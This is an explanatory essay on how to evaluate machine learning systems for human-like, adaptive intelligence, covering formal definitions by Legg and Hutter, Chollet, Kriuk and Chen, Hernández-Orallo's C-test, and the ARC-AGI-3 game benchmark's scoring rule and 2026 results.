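# Evaluating machine learning systems for human-like intelligence: what an evaluation ecosystem would need to measure

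## Why task scores do not measure human-like intelligence

Machine learning systems are computer programs that get most of their abilities from data or trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers cannot fully predict what such a system will be able to do, so they test it, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because every system takes the same test and rerunning it is inexpensive.

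Some researchers want to measure human-like intelligence, which they understand as the ability to adapt to the kinds of problems people face, including those of a changing social and cultural world. Task scores mostly miss this ability. It does not require a machine to solve every possible problem or to make the mistakes people make. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "human-like" more narrowly, for systems whose errors and doubts resemble ours, and "human-level" for systems that only match human accuracy.

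An environment is a simulated or real world in which a system acts, observes what happens and acts again; a video game is the usual example. An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes or reasoning and carries out its actions. Test-time adaptation means the changes a system makes in response to a task during the test, by reasoning, searching, taking notes or training further. A score therefore reflects the model, harness and computing budget together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

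### The argument from ecological niches

*Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021), by Manfred Eppe and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, clearly states the case for starting from the human environment. It is an interview in which Eppe, a computer scientist in Hamburg, questions Oudeyer, who heads a laboratory at the French research institute Inria.

Oudeyer argues that each species has evolved to solve the problems of its own niche. Ants cope with extremes of climate and chemistry that people handle badly, and animals that live where eyes are useless have a far better sense of smell than ours. Judged from the ant's position, human intelligence is "not so good". Vernet (2021), in *Mind of an AI*, quotes him as saying that an earthworm would be lost in human society and a person would do no better in soil. Oudeyer concludes that there is no natural ranking of intelligences and that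 artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the sense of a machine that is good at everything, does not exist.

He then argues that the human niche is distinctive because of other people, whose ways keep changing. People invent concepts and tools, share them and pass them on, a process he calls cultural evolution. Ants also have a rich social life, but it does not change in this way. People use language to pass on their inventions and to help make new ones, such as mathematics. Every invention changes the environment to which the next generation has to adapt.

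He concludes from this that a machine meant to be intelligent in the human world must be able to keep learning the rules of new games and new kinds of social interaction, as children must. A machine that had mastered every existing game would still fall short if it could not learn new ones.

In deep reinforcement learning, agents learn sequences of decisions from rewards. Oudeyer asked how many of the field's 2021 benchmarks involved complex social problems, and answered, "Very little!" Yet infants who understand hardly any language can already guess what someone is trying to do and offer to help. He said the field lacked "an ecosystem that is relevant for training and then evaluating" learning machines. An evaluation ecosystem would include environments, scoring rules, human data, hidden test sets and the institutions that let researchers test systems repeatedly.

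Researchers disagree about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that in December 2025 LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, argued publicly that human intelligence only looks general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) answer that people never have enough time or memory, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Chollet gives an example of how narrow human ability can be. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful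 of points on a page, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write.

The dispute matters less for measurement than its tone suggests, because Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, and every test is finite.

One philosophical objection is that intelligence takes many forms that nobody can put on one scale, a view that *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls "pluralism". For example, the desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest. But if every strategy that suits its niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

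Oudeyer avoids this problem by choosing the niche first. In an earlier commentary, *Development, evolution and complex systems*, Oudeyer called identifying a precise target ecosystem "crucial" to any attempt to build advanced cognitive machines. Once researchers choose the human ecosystem, they can compare how two machines handle its problems, even if comparing an ant with a person makes no sense.

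### Having a skill and acquiring one

In the 1970s many researchers thought that a machine able to play chess well would have to think much as people do. The computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that human chess involves planning, evaluation, several kinds of learning, and study from books. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess machine and little else. People need all those abilities to play chess, as Chollet points out, but a program can play well by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

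Chollet argues that a strong human chess player had to learn the game, so the player's skill is good evidence that they can learn other things. A program may have acquired the same skill in some other way, in which case its skill is not good evidence of that ability. Chollet concludes that skill at a task does not by itself demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of new tasks.

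*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied over 1,000 people and 121 two-player board games, almost all of them new to the players. In one experiment, 238 participants read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated who would win, without playing. For the 78 games where the result of perfect play could be computed, the estimates tracked it reasonably well (R² = 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A model that looks one move ahead and simulates about six games reproduced people's estimates better than a model that searches deeply (R² = 0.81 against 0.65). So people seem to make reasonably good judgments about new games with a small amount of rough but sensible thinking.

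However, the games were all related to tic-tac-toe, and the players already had years of experience with other games. A fair comparison has to account for what each side already knew.

An evaluation of human-like intelligence has to account for how much practice a system needs. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a test in which people and programs had ten lives to learn each of ten new games. The median person solved nine games. A standard deep reinforcement learning method did not complete a single level, and agents that relied on a language model alone never solved more than one level in any game. The paper's own learning program solved all ten games, so the failures were specific to particular methods. Agents that had a correct model of the game from the start solved most games in their first life, which suggests that the hard part was finding out how the game worked.

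*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes how AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, learned near-optimal play for nine altered versions of chess. This is learning, but AlphaZero learned each version from scratch, whereas a chess player who hears of a rule change keeps nearly everything they know and adjusts their play.

These cases differ in skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Chollet defines intelligence as this efficiency and gives a formula for it. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but agrees that it is a manifestation of intelligence. Skill-acquisition efficiency is worth testing for even if only this weaker claim is true.

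### How to buy a high score

Chollet's word for the problem is "buying" skill. Developers can pay with knowledge that they build into a system, or with training data.

A lookup table is a very simple learner. It stores situations, each with a good action attached, and responds to a new situation by repeating the action for the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. Yet it would be no better at learning than when it started, because how well it generalizes beyond its examples depends on a fixed measure of similarity, which more data does not change.

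Real systems do better than lookup tables. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained neural networks on up to 15.3 billion move scores, which the chess engine Stockfish produced for positions from 10 million human games. The best network played at grandmaster level. It also handled positions absent from its training, and the paper rules out memorisation as the explanation. Skill that comes from extensive training can therefore be real and extend to new cases of the same task, but this training produced skill only at chess.

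A system can score well on a task and still fail when conditions change. OpenAI's Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, Chollet recounts, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Language models have shown a similar weakness at chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that a model with reasoning switched on proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar positions, even though it used about five times as much reasoning there as in familiar ones. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should slow down in an unfamiliar one but still make legal moves. Human players slowed down but kept to the rules when given unfamiliar notation. However, nobody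 had tested people on the same positions, so the comparison is indirect.

Engineering can buy points too. An example from ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, shows how many. On one game Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% inside a harness that outside researchers had built. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. Some of the intelligence behind the 97.1% was plainly that of the people who wrote the harness. (A cruder route to a high score is contamination, the presence of test tasks or close copies of them in the training data.)

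A task score does not show how a system reached its answer. Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that the same correct answer may come from an idea that would transfer to other problems, a memorised pattern, a fragile rule of thumb, a long search or many guesses. They imagine two systems that both fail at first and later give the right answer. One works out what was wrong with its first attempt and changes that part, while the other generates new candidates until one passes. Both are legitimate ways to solve a problem, but only the first gives direct evidence of learning from the failure.

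### When the task is what matters

Many people who pay for AI only want the task done. Chollet agrees that task performance is a good measure when the only aim is to handle the task as specified, and *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) accepts that task success alone may be enough for a narrow system. Ying and colleagues add that copying human error patterns could even do harm in theorem proving or protein structure prediction. Oudeyer told Vernet that language models were very useful to industry without needing to understand sentences as people do.

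Current models are also useful for a much wider range of work than Deep Blue ever was. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs its benchmarks to expose what machines still lack, writes that these models "excel at reasoning" and that coding tools based on them have found a large market. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. If that is the aim, it is natural to collect scores on that work.

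In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evidence already shows that it does. As Erika Johnson explains for the University of California, they reason that people judge one another's intelligence by what they do across many fields, without inspecting how they do it, and that no individual is good at everything. The four researchers apply the same standard to machines in three tiers: ordinary conversation, then olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems in several subjects, then revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the leading models of early 2026 had passed the first two. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their claim that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" by "reasonable standards".

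People treated chess as a sign of thought until a machine won at it. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist cited in Scientific American, has complained that people redefine real intelligence after each such defeat. Chollet answers that the intelligence in a chess program was that of its makers. This is convincing for Deep Blue, but much less so for a single model that does well in dozens of subjects. No engineer prepared all those answers, so such breadth is good evidence of ability.

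A model's success on a wide range of tasks does not show how much new experience it would need to learn something its training did not cover. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether they ask what a system can do or what it can learn to do. Testing the first kind requires adding benchmarks indefinitely, while the second has an obvious measure, which is how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

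### What an evaluation would have to measure

Taken together, Oudeyer's account of the human niche and Chollet's distinction between skill and learning imply five things to measure:

- How quickly a system learns an environment it has never met, counting its experience from first contact and allowing for what it knew beforehand.
- Whether it has learned the rules or only a trick that happens to work. Kim and Kim propose changing the surface of a task while keeping the underlying relation, and then changing the relation itself. Behaviour should hold steady in the first case and shift in the second.
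- Whether it goes on learning as the environment changes, and keeps what is still useful from before. A test that stops after one game cannot show this.
- What it learns from and with others, including how well it works out their goals and takes part in joint ones.
- What it sets out to learn when nobody gives it a goal. Oudeyer's group built learning systems that seek out whatever they are currently getting better at predicting or controlling, and these systems moved through stages of growing complexity that no one had programmed. There is no winning position in such a case, so a scorer first has to decide what would count as doing well.

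## Formal definitions of adaptive intelligence

To test how well a system adapts, a tester first has to decide what quantity to estimate. Several researchers have defined such a quantity with a formula. Nobody can compute the most ambitious of these formulas exactly, but they show what a tester has to hold fixed and where the tester has to make a choice.

### Universal intelligence

The broadest attempt comes from Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They took psychologists' definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would work for a person, a monkey or a learning program, so they left out anything tied to human senses or language. The agent finds out how well it is doing only through a number, the reward. Their formula is:

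Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
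- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights cannot all be equal, because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that continues with 58 also fits the same four numbers.

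Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and a more complex one with K = 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. A's score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1, or about 0.228. B's is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 0.9, or about 0.153. A scores higher because the simple environment counts eight times as much, even though B has the higher unweighted average, 0.7 to 0.5. With these rewards, B would win only if the environments' K values differed by less than one bit.

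The formula gives sensible results in extreme cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that tracks which actions were rewarded after which observations scores higher than one that acts at random. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still uses this theory of "Universal AI" to mark the end point of a continuum of machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter did not give a score for humans. They expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but thought that only experiments could show how well people would do in others.

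Learning counts towards Υ, since an agent that works out its environment early has more time to collect rewards. But Υ has no term for what the agent knew beforehand. A program with ready-made solutions to thousands of simple environments would get full credit for them, as long as it could recognise which environment it was in.

Legg and Hutter also acknowledge two technical problems. The first is that no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, so nobody can compute K in general. They suggest replacing it with Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and is computable in principle.

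The other problem, the choice of reference machine, is harder to fix. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of that interpreter. But K is in an exponent, so small changes in K can have large effects on the score. If a different reference machine swapped the two toy environments, so that the 5-bit one took 2 bits and the 2-bit one took 5, agent A would score 0.053 and agent B 0.241. This three-bit shift reverses their ranking, and a real interpreter is far longer. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine is simple. That is plausible for an agent that does well nearly everywhere, but it does not help much with agents that have different strengths, as all agents built so far do.

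### The prototype tests

José Hernández-Orallo's research group in Valencia tried to turn this line of thought into a practical test. Their project, Anytime Universal Intelligence, aimed for a test that would suit people, animals and machines, adjust to the examinee's level, and give a better estimate the longer it ran. Insa Cabrera (2010), in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes*, built the software. It randomly generated environments in which the examinee could move around and encounter objects and other agents, and it scored the examinee's performance.

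Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, then gave the same tests to a group of people and to Q-learning, a standard and fairly simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. Insa Cabrera checked whether the difference in scores matched the expected difference in intelligence, with people far ahead.

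The scores gave no grounds for ranking the people above or below the Q-learning algorithm. Q-learning cannot read a sentence or guess what a stranger wants, so a test whose scores don't distinguish it from an adult leaves out something important.

The likely cause is the choice of environments, since the randomly generated ones almost never called for social behaviour or other complex abilities. The formula halves an environment's weight for every bit in the program that describes it, and describing another agent with plans of its own takes a long program. An environment that takes 100 bits more than a simple one gets less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the simple one's weight, so random sampling by these weights will practically never select it. If people are distinguished by how they handle other people and complicated situations, the test had almost no chance of detecting it.

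Υ is the wrong measure for anyone interested in human-like intelligence if social skill counts for little in universal intelligence, as a defender of the formula could consistently argue. Testers could try to fix this by excluding unhelpful environments. Insa Cabrera warned in 2010 that not every random environment is useful for measuring intelligence. But the formula gives no rule for deciding which ones are useful, so testers would have to supply their own.

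These were early prototypes with a single algorithm, and a small test can fail for more ordinary reasons, such as an interface that confuses people. The 2011 thesis lists the reliability of its results, social behaviour and a better match of complexity as areas for further work.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet starts at the other end. He asks the tester to name a scope, meaning the set of tasks that count, and then measures how efficiently a system acquires skill within it. His formula for the case where a system only needs to become good enough at each task is:

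I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

The inner sum runs over every curriculum C, or course of practice, that gets the system to the required skill. GD, P and E are all measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

| Term | What it means | What a tester can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tasks that count | Choose it |
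| ω, task value | How much the tester cares about a task | Choose it |
| θ, skill threshold | The level of skill that counts as having learned the task | Choose it, then observe whether the system gets there |
| p(C) | The probability of each successful course of practice | Estimate the overall success rate from repeated runs |
| P, priors | The share of the solution that the system contains before it starts | Limit the tasks to knowledge that every test-taker should have |
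| E, experience | The new and relevant information that the system receives in practice, relative to the length of the solution | Count examples, attempts or moves |
| GD, generalization difficulty | The share of the solution still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice | Use unseen tasks that differ from the practice ones |

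Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and three systems become equally good at it. For simplicity, assume that the value and skill terms equal 1 and that each system always succeeds.

The first system learns quickly. It starts with 20 of the 100 bits and picks up the other 80 in practice, so P + E is 1. With a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.4, it scores 0.4. The second system starts with the same knowledge but learns slowly and has to repeat the same lessons several times. It receives 180 bits in practice, which raises P + E to 2 and lowers its score to 0.2. The third system's developers built in 90 of the 100 bits. It needs only 10 more, so P + E is again 1, but it has very little left to generalize. If its GD is 0.05, it scores 0.05. An ordinary benchmark would have given all three systems the same mark.

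Nobody can calculate P, E or GD in practice because their definitions, like that of K, depend on shortest programs. Priors are the hardest of the three to estimate for current language models, whose training data covers so much of what people have written that no one can say how much of a given solution a model already contains. Chollet proposes controlling priors instead of measuring them, by using tasks that need only the basic knowledge that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The tasks exclude language and learned symbols. He adds that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, a rule that, read strictly, would exclude every leading model of 2026.

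Experience is easier to approximate. ARC-AGI-3, for example, counts the actions a system takes in an unfamiliar game. This count measures experience only roughly, because some actions reveal much more about the game's rules than others. The formula also has no term for computation, so a system that searches for a week gets the same score as one that answers in a second if both learned from the same data.

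So the formula works more as a guide to designing tests than as a way of scoring them. Hernández-Orallo (2026) writes in *Artificiality's First Exam* that the formalism "plays no operative role" in ARC, the series of benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper, because people designed most of the items by hand and set their difficulty by how well other people did.

Working in a very small world makes it possible to get closer to the formula. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds artificial worlds from combinations of rules and withholds some of the rules during training. The number and choice of withheld rules determine the difficulty. This gives an explicit, computable scale, which the paper points out is missing from Legg and Hutter's work. The approach sacrifices breadth, however, and the paper describes even its hardest level as only a small step towards the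 broad generalization that Chollet had in mind.

### Two proposals from 2026

Another gap in Chollet's basic setup is that the system starts each task without anything it learned from earlier tasks, so the score cannot show whether learning one task ruins its performance on another. He notes that the definitions could be extended to cover a lifetime of learning, but the formula above does not cover it.

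Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, makes this part of the definition. A system has "artificial adaptive intelligence", relative to some range of tasks and contexts, if a substantial fraction of the decisions that govern its behaviour meet three conditions:

- The system makes the decision itself, from the properties of the task, and no person makes it from outside.
- The system can revise the decision when the task or context changes, without a person retraining, redeploying or re-specifying it.
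- Adapting to one task does not destroy the system's competence at earlier ones.

Adaptive intelligence under this definition is a matter of degree, and Kriuk proposes an index to measure it. The simpler version takes the proportion by which a system reduces the number of settings people have to choose for each task, compared with a system that experts have tuned by hand, and multiplies it by relative performance. If the hand-tuned system needs 50 settings and the adaptive one needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is (1 − 5/50) × 0.95, or 0.855.

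Kriuk would have testers report two budgets for every result on a new kind of task, one for the examples the system saw and one for the decisions people made on its behalf. Testers can count both, unlike the quantities in the other formulas. The second budget is needed because the people who write a model's harness do part of the adapting. Reporting both budgets with the score would be a clear improvement on reporting the score alone.

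The index has an obvious flaw as a measure of intelligence, though, because a system with no settings could get a perfect 1 even if it needed a million attempts at every new task. The count also depends on what the tester lists as a setting, and Kriuk accepts that different lists can give the same system different values. The monograph is theoretical and reports no new experiments, so it is not yet clear how much the index would vary between testers.

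In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) criticises six existing definitions and proposes another. He judges them by criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. The replacement should stay reasonably close to ordinary use and be exact, scientifically fruitful and simple.

He finds that defining intelligence as adaptation to environments is too broad, which is also the problem with pluralism. Even tardigrades, which survive freezing and high pressure, would count as intelligent. This objection applies to the loose wording but not to Legg and Hutter's formula, because a tardigrade would not learn to collect rewards in many different environments.

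His objections to learning efficiency vary in strength. He takes Chollet to assume unlimited data, but the formula penalizes data use. He also points out that children learn better than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. That fits ordinary usage poorly, but a tester could accept it. A more serious objection concerns which of two students is more intelligent. One learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90% of the material, while the other starts slowly but is faster after that point. Chollet's formula does rank them, but the ranking can change with the threshold θ, which the tester picks.

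Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. To score a system by this definition, an evaluator has to decide what the system should predict and what counts as a benefit.

### Can a measure avoid choosing its environments?

The choice of which problems to count more keeps recurring for a mathematical reason. The No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet cites, shows that any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. A measure that weighted all problems equally would therefore give every learner the same score, so telling learners apart requires counting some problems more than others.

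Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that Legg and Hutter's definition is "not feasible", because no finite system can be strong at everything computable. This objection is only partly right. The theorem does not apply directly to Legg and Hutter's measure, because the measure does not weight all problems equally, and a scale can be useful even if no system reaches the top. But giving simpler problems more weight, as Legg and Hutter do, is itself a choice, and it depends on a further choice of reference machine.

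Chen raises the related difficulty that nobody can list every environment, so any test will be biased towards the ones it includes. A test with an incomplete list can still be useful, but it needs a rule for choosing environments, just as an opinion poll needs a rule for choosing whom to ask. For tests of intelligence, that rule is in dispute.

Hernández-Orallo, who has worked on universal tests for decades, helped devise the C-test in the late 1990s. It asks the examinee to continue a sequence of letters, and sets the difficulty by Levin's Kt on a minimal computer. His 2026 version replaces the minimal computer with a language model. One of his examples shows why: the sequence H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N gives the first letters of the symbols of the chemical elements, in order. A minimal computer with no chemistry built in can do little better than store the letters one by one, whereas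 a language model needs only the hint "chemical elements".

He scores a hint by how improbable its words are under the model, given the sequence so far. An item's difficulty, in bits, is the score of the lowest-scoring hint that lets the model continue the sequence correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the model processes along the way. An automatic procedure generated 151 sequences and dropped those that gave inconsistent results or had a rival continuation with a similar score. With the small model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 sequences remained. Twelve language models then took the test, and they succeeded less often as the difficulty rose (correlation −0.79). For the ten models that also appear in a general capability index by the research group Epoch AI, the test's ranking agreed fairly well with the index's (0.76).

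This is a good result for a scale that does not use human scores to set difficulty. The data also show the reference-machine problem. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Haiku's fitted success rate fell to one in three at 105 bits, and Flash-Lite's did so at 94. With another small model, Phi-4, as the reference, the order reversed, with Haiku at 97 bits and Flash-Lite at 125. Only 38 items remained with Phi-4, so chance may have contributed to the reversal. The large gaps were more stable. GPT-5.6 Sol lasted to the highest difficulty with all three reference models tested, and the same two small models always came last. This roughly matches the toy example, where changing the machine can reverse a modest lead but would not put an agent ahead if it is worse at everything.

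Hernández-Orallo uses a language model as the yardstick, which builds human culture into a measure that began as an attempt to do without it. He acknowledges this and lists as a limitation that the items are in English and lean towards Western culture. Someone could substitute another language or culture, but the measure would still depend on that choice. His test also uses only sequences, so it does not yet show how a system learns by acting. Legg and Hutter made the same criticism of the original C-test.

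Chollet defends limiting the scope to human tasks, calling a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but "necessary" because these are the only tasks we can currently approach and assess. That now looks too strong, since researchers can generate sequences too hard for any current model and still know the right answer, and they can build artificial worlds with a known difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent because it speaks of "general" intelligence but covers only human tasks. This disagreement is mostly about a word, because the formula works for any scope. They propose judging machines by how well they learn anything important that people can do, along with useful things that people cannot, which requires someone to decide what is important.

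The human niche, then, has no special standing in a definition of intelligence. Insa Cabrera complains that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures humanity and not intelligence. A milder form of this objection applies to a test built on human tasks. But the choice is a principled one for people who want to know how a machine will cope among humans, because those are the problems it will face. People can also take the same test, so researchers can check whether the tasks are solvable and whether the scores make sense. The prototype tests failed this kind of check, and nobody would have noticed if only algorithms had taken them.

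Most of the work remains after choosing the human niche, because there is no agreed list of human problems or of how much each should count. The problems differ between a village and a trading floor, and between a child and a retired engineer. Two honest testers could choose different samples and rank the same systems differently. The best they can do is publish how they sampled tasks and check whether the ranking holds for another sample. They also have to keep sampling, because people keep inventing new problems and a sample of today's tasks will gradually become outdated.

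## Learning an unfamiliar game: ARC-AGI-3

Testing for intelligence as Chollet defines it requires tasks that nobody has prepared the system for and that call only for basic knowledge, along with a way to measure how much experience the system uses. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet helped design and the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is meant to meet these requirements with simple video games. The top score rose from 0.5% to 100% within eight months. How much that rise means depends partly on the harness around the model, which the foundation and OpenAI have argued about.

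### The games

The games come with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. After every action the player sees the new grid, sometimes at the end of a short animation. Nothing moves while the player thinks, so fast reflexes don't help.

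Suppose that pressing a key moves a small square to the right and shortens a bar at the edge of the screen. The player has to experiment to find out whether they control the square, whether the bar shows how many moves remain, and whether either has anything to do with winning.

Each game has at least six levels. The first teaches the controls and is easy enough that random key presses sometimes complete it. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers leave out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". That leaves roughly the basic knowledge that Chollet wanted tests to assume, plus some intuitive physics such as gravity and bouncing. Members of the public spent a median of 7.4 minutes on an attempt.

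The ARC Prize Foundation says the games target four abilities:

- **Exploration.** The player has to act to get information, because the game volunteers almost none.
- **Modelling.** The player has to turn what it sees into a world model, which is an internal account of how an environment works that a system can use to predict and plan.
- **Goal-setting.** The player has to work out which future state is worth aiming for.
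- **Planning and execution.** The player has to find a series of actions that leads to the goal, and change course when something unexpected happens.

Goal-setting in ARC-AGI-3 is much narrower than the ability that interests Oudeyer, choosing what to learn. The designers pick each game's winning condition, and the player only has to discover it.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. The scores below are for the semi-private games unless noted otherwise.

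### How a run turns into a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. An action is a move that affects the game. Reasoning, tool use and anything else the system does between moves are free. For each level that the agent completes, the formula is:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the number of actions the median player needed to finish the level the first time they played the game. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation squared the ratio because it thought that giving 50% for twice as many actions, as a plain ratio would, was too generous.

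The game score is an average of the level scores in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The total score is the plain average over all games. Here is an example for a game with five levels, where the human baseline is 10 actions on each:

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
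| 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 4.75 |

The game score is 4.75/15, or 31.7%. The agent finished four of the five levels and matched the human baseline on two of them. A test that counted only completed levels would have given it 80%.

An agent that beats the baseline scores above 1 on a level, up to a maximum of 1.15 according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. For example, an agent that needs 9 actions where people need 10 has a squared ratio of 1.23 and receives 1.15. The text of the foundation's paper also gives the maximum as 115%, but the paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32.

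This bonus can make up for poor play on another completed level in the same game, but the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. An agent that finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it plays them.

The scoring rule combines level completion and efficiency into one number, which makes middling scores hard to interpret. An agent that finishes every level of every game but always takes twice as many actions as people do would score 25%. An agent that matches people on the first three of five levels of each game and then gets stuck would score 40%. The second agent isn't obviously the better learner, since it never finishes a game.

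To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on the score for that level, which would have earned less than 4% even if the agent had finished it. But an agent has to finish one level to reach the next, so one stopped on level 2 also misses the later levels, which carry the most weight and which it might have played well. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, but its reason covers only the level where the agent was stopped.

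### Results from March to December 2026

The foundation held a preview competition in the summer of 2025. The winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up built a map of the grids it had encountered and the actions that led from one to another. Both programs tried as many promising actions as they could, relying on chance to reach a win.

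Large language models did much worse at the launch in March 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. The next Anthropic model to take the record, Opus 4.8, scored 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* put the cost of the test at over $10,000.

Scores rose quickly in the summer. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of the models it has tested, shows OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on 9 July and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The model translated games into algebraic notation, worked out equations for reflections by itself, and solved five games that no model had solved before.

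OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in early September, scoring 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Both scores were records, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

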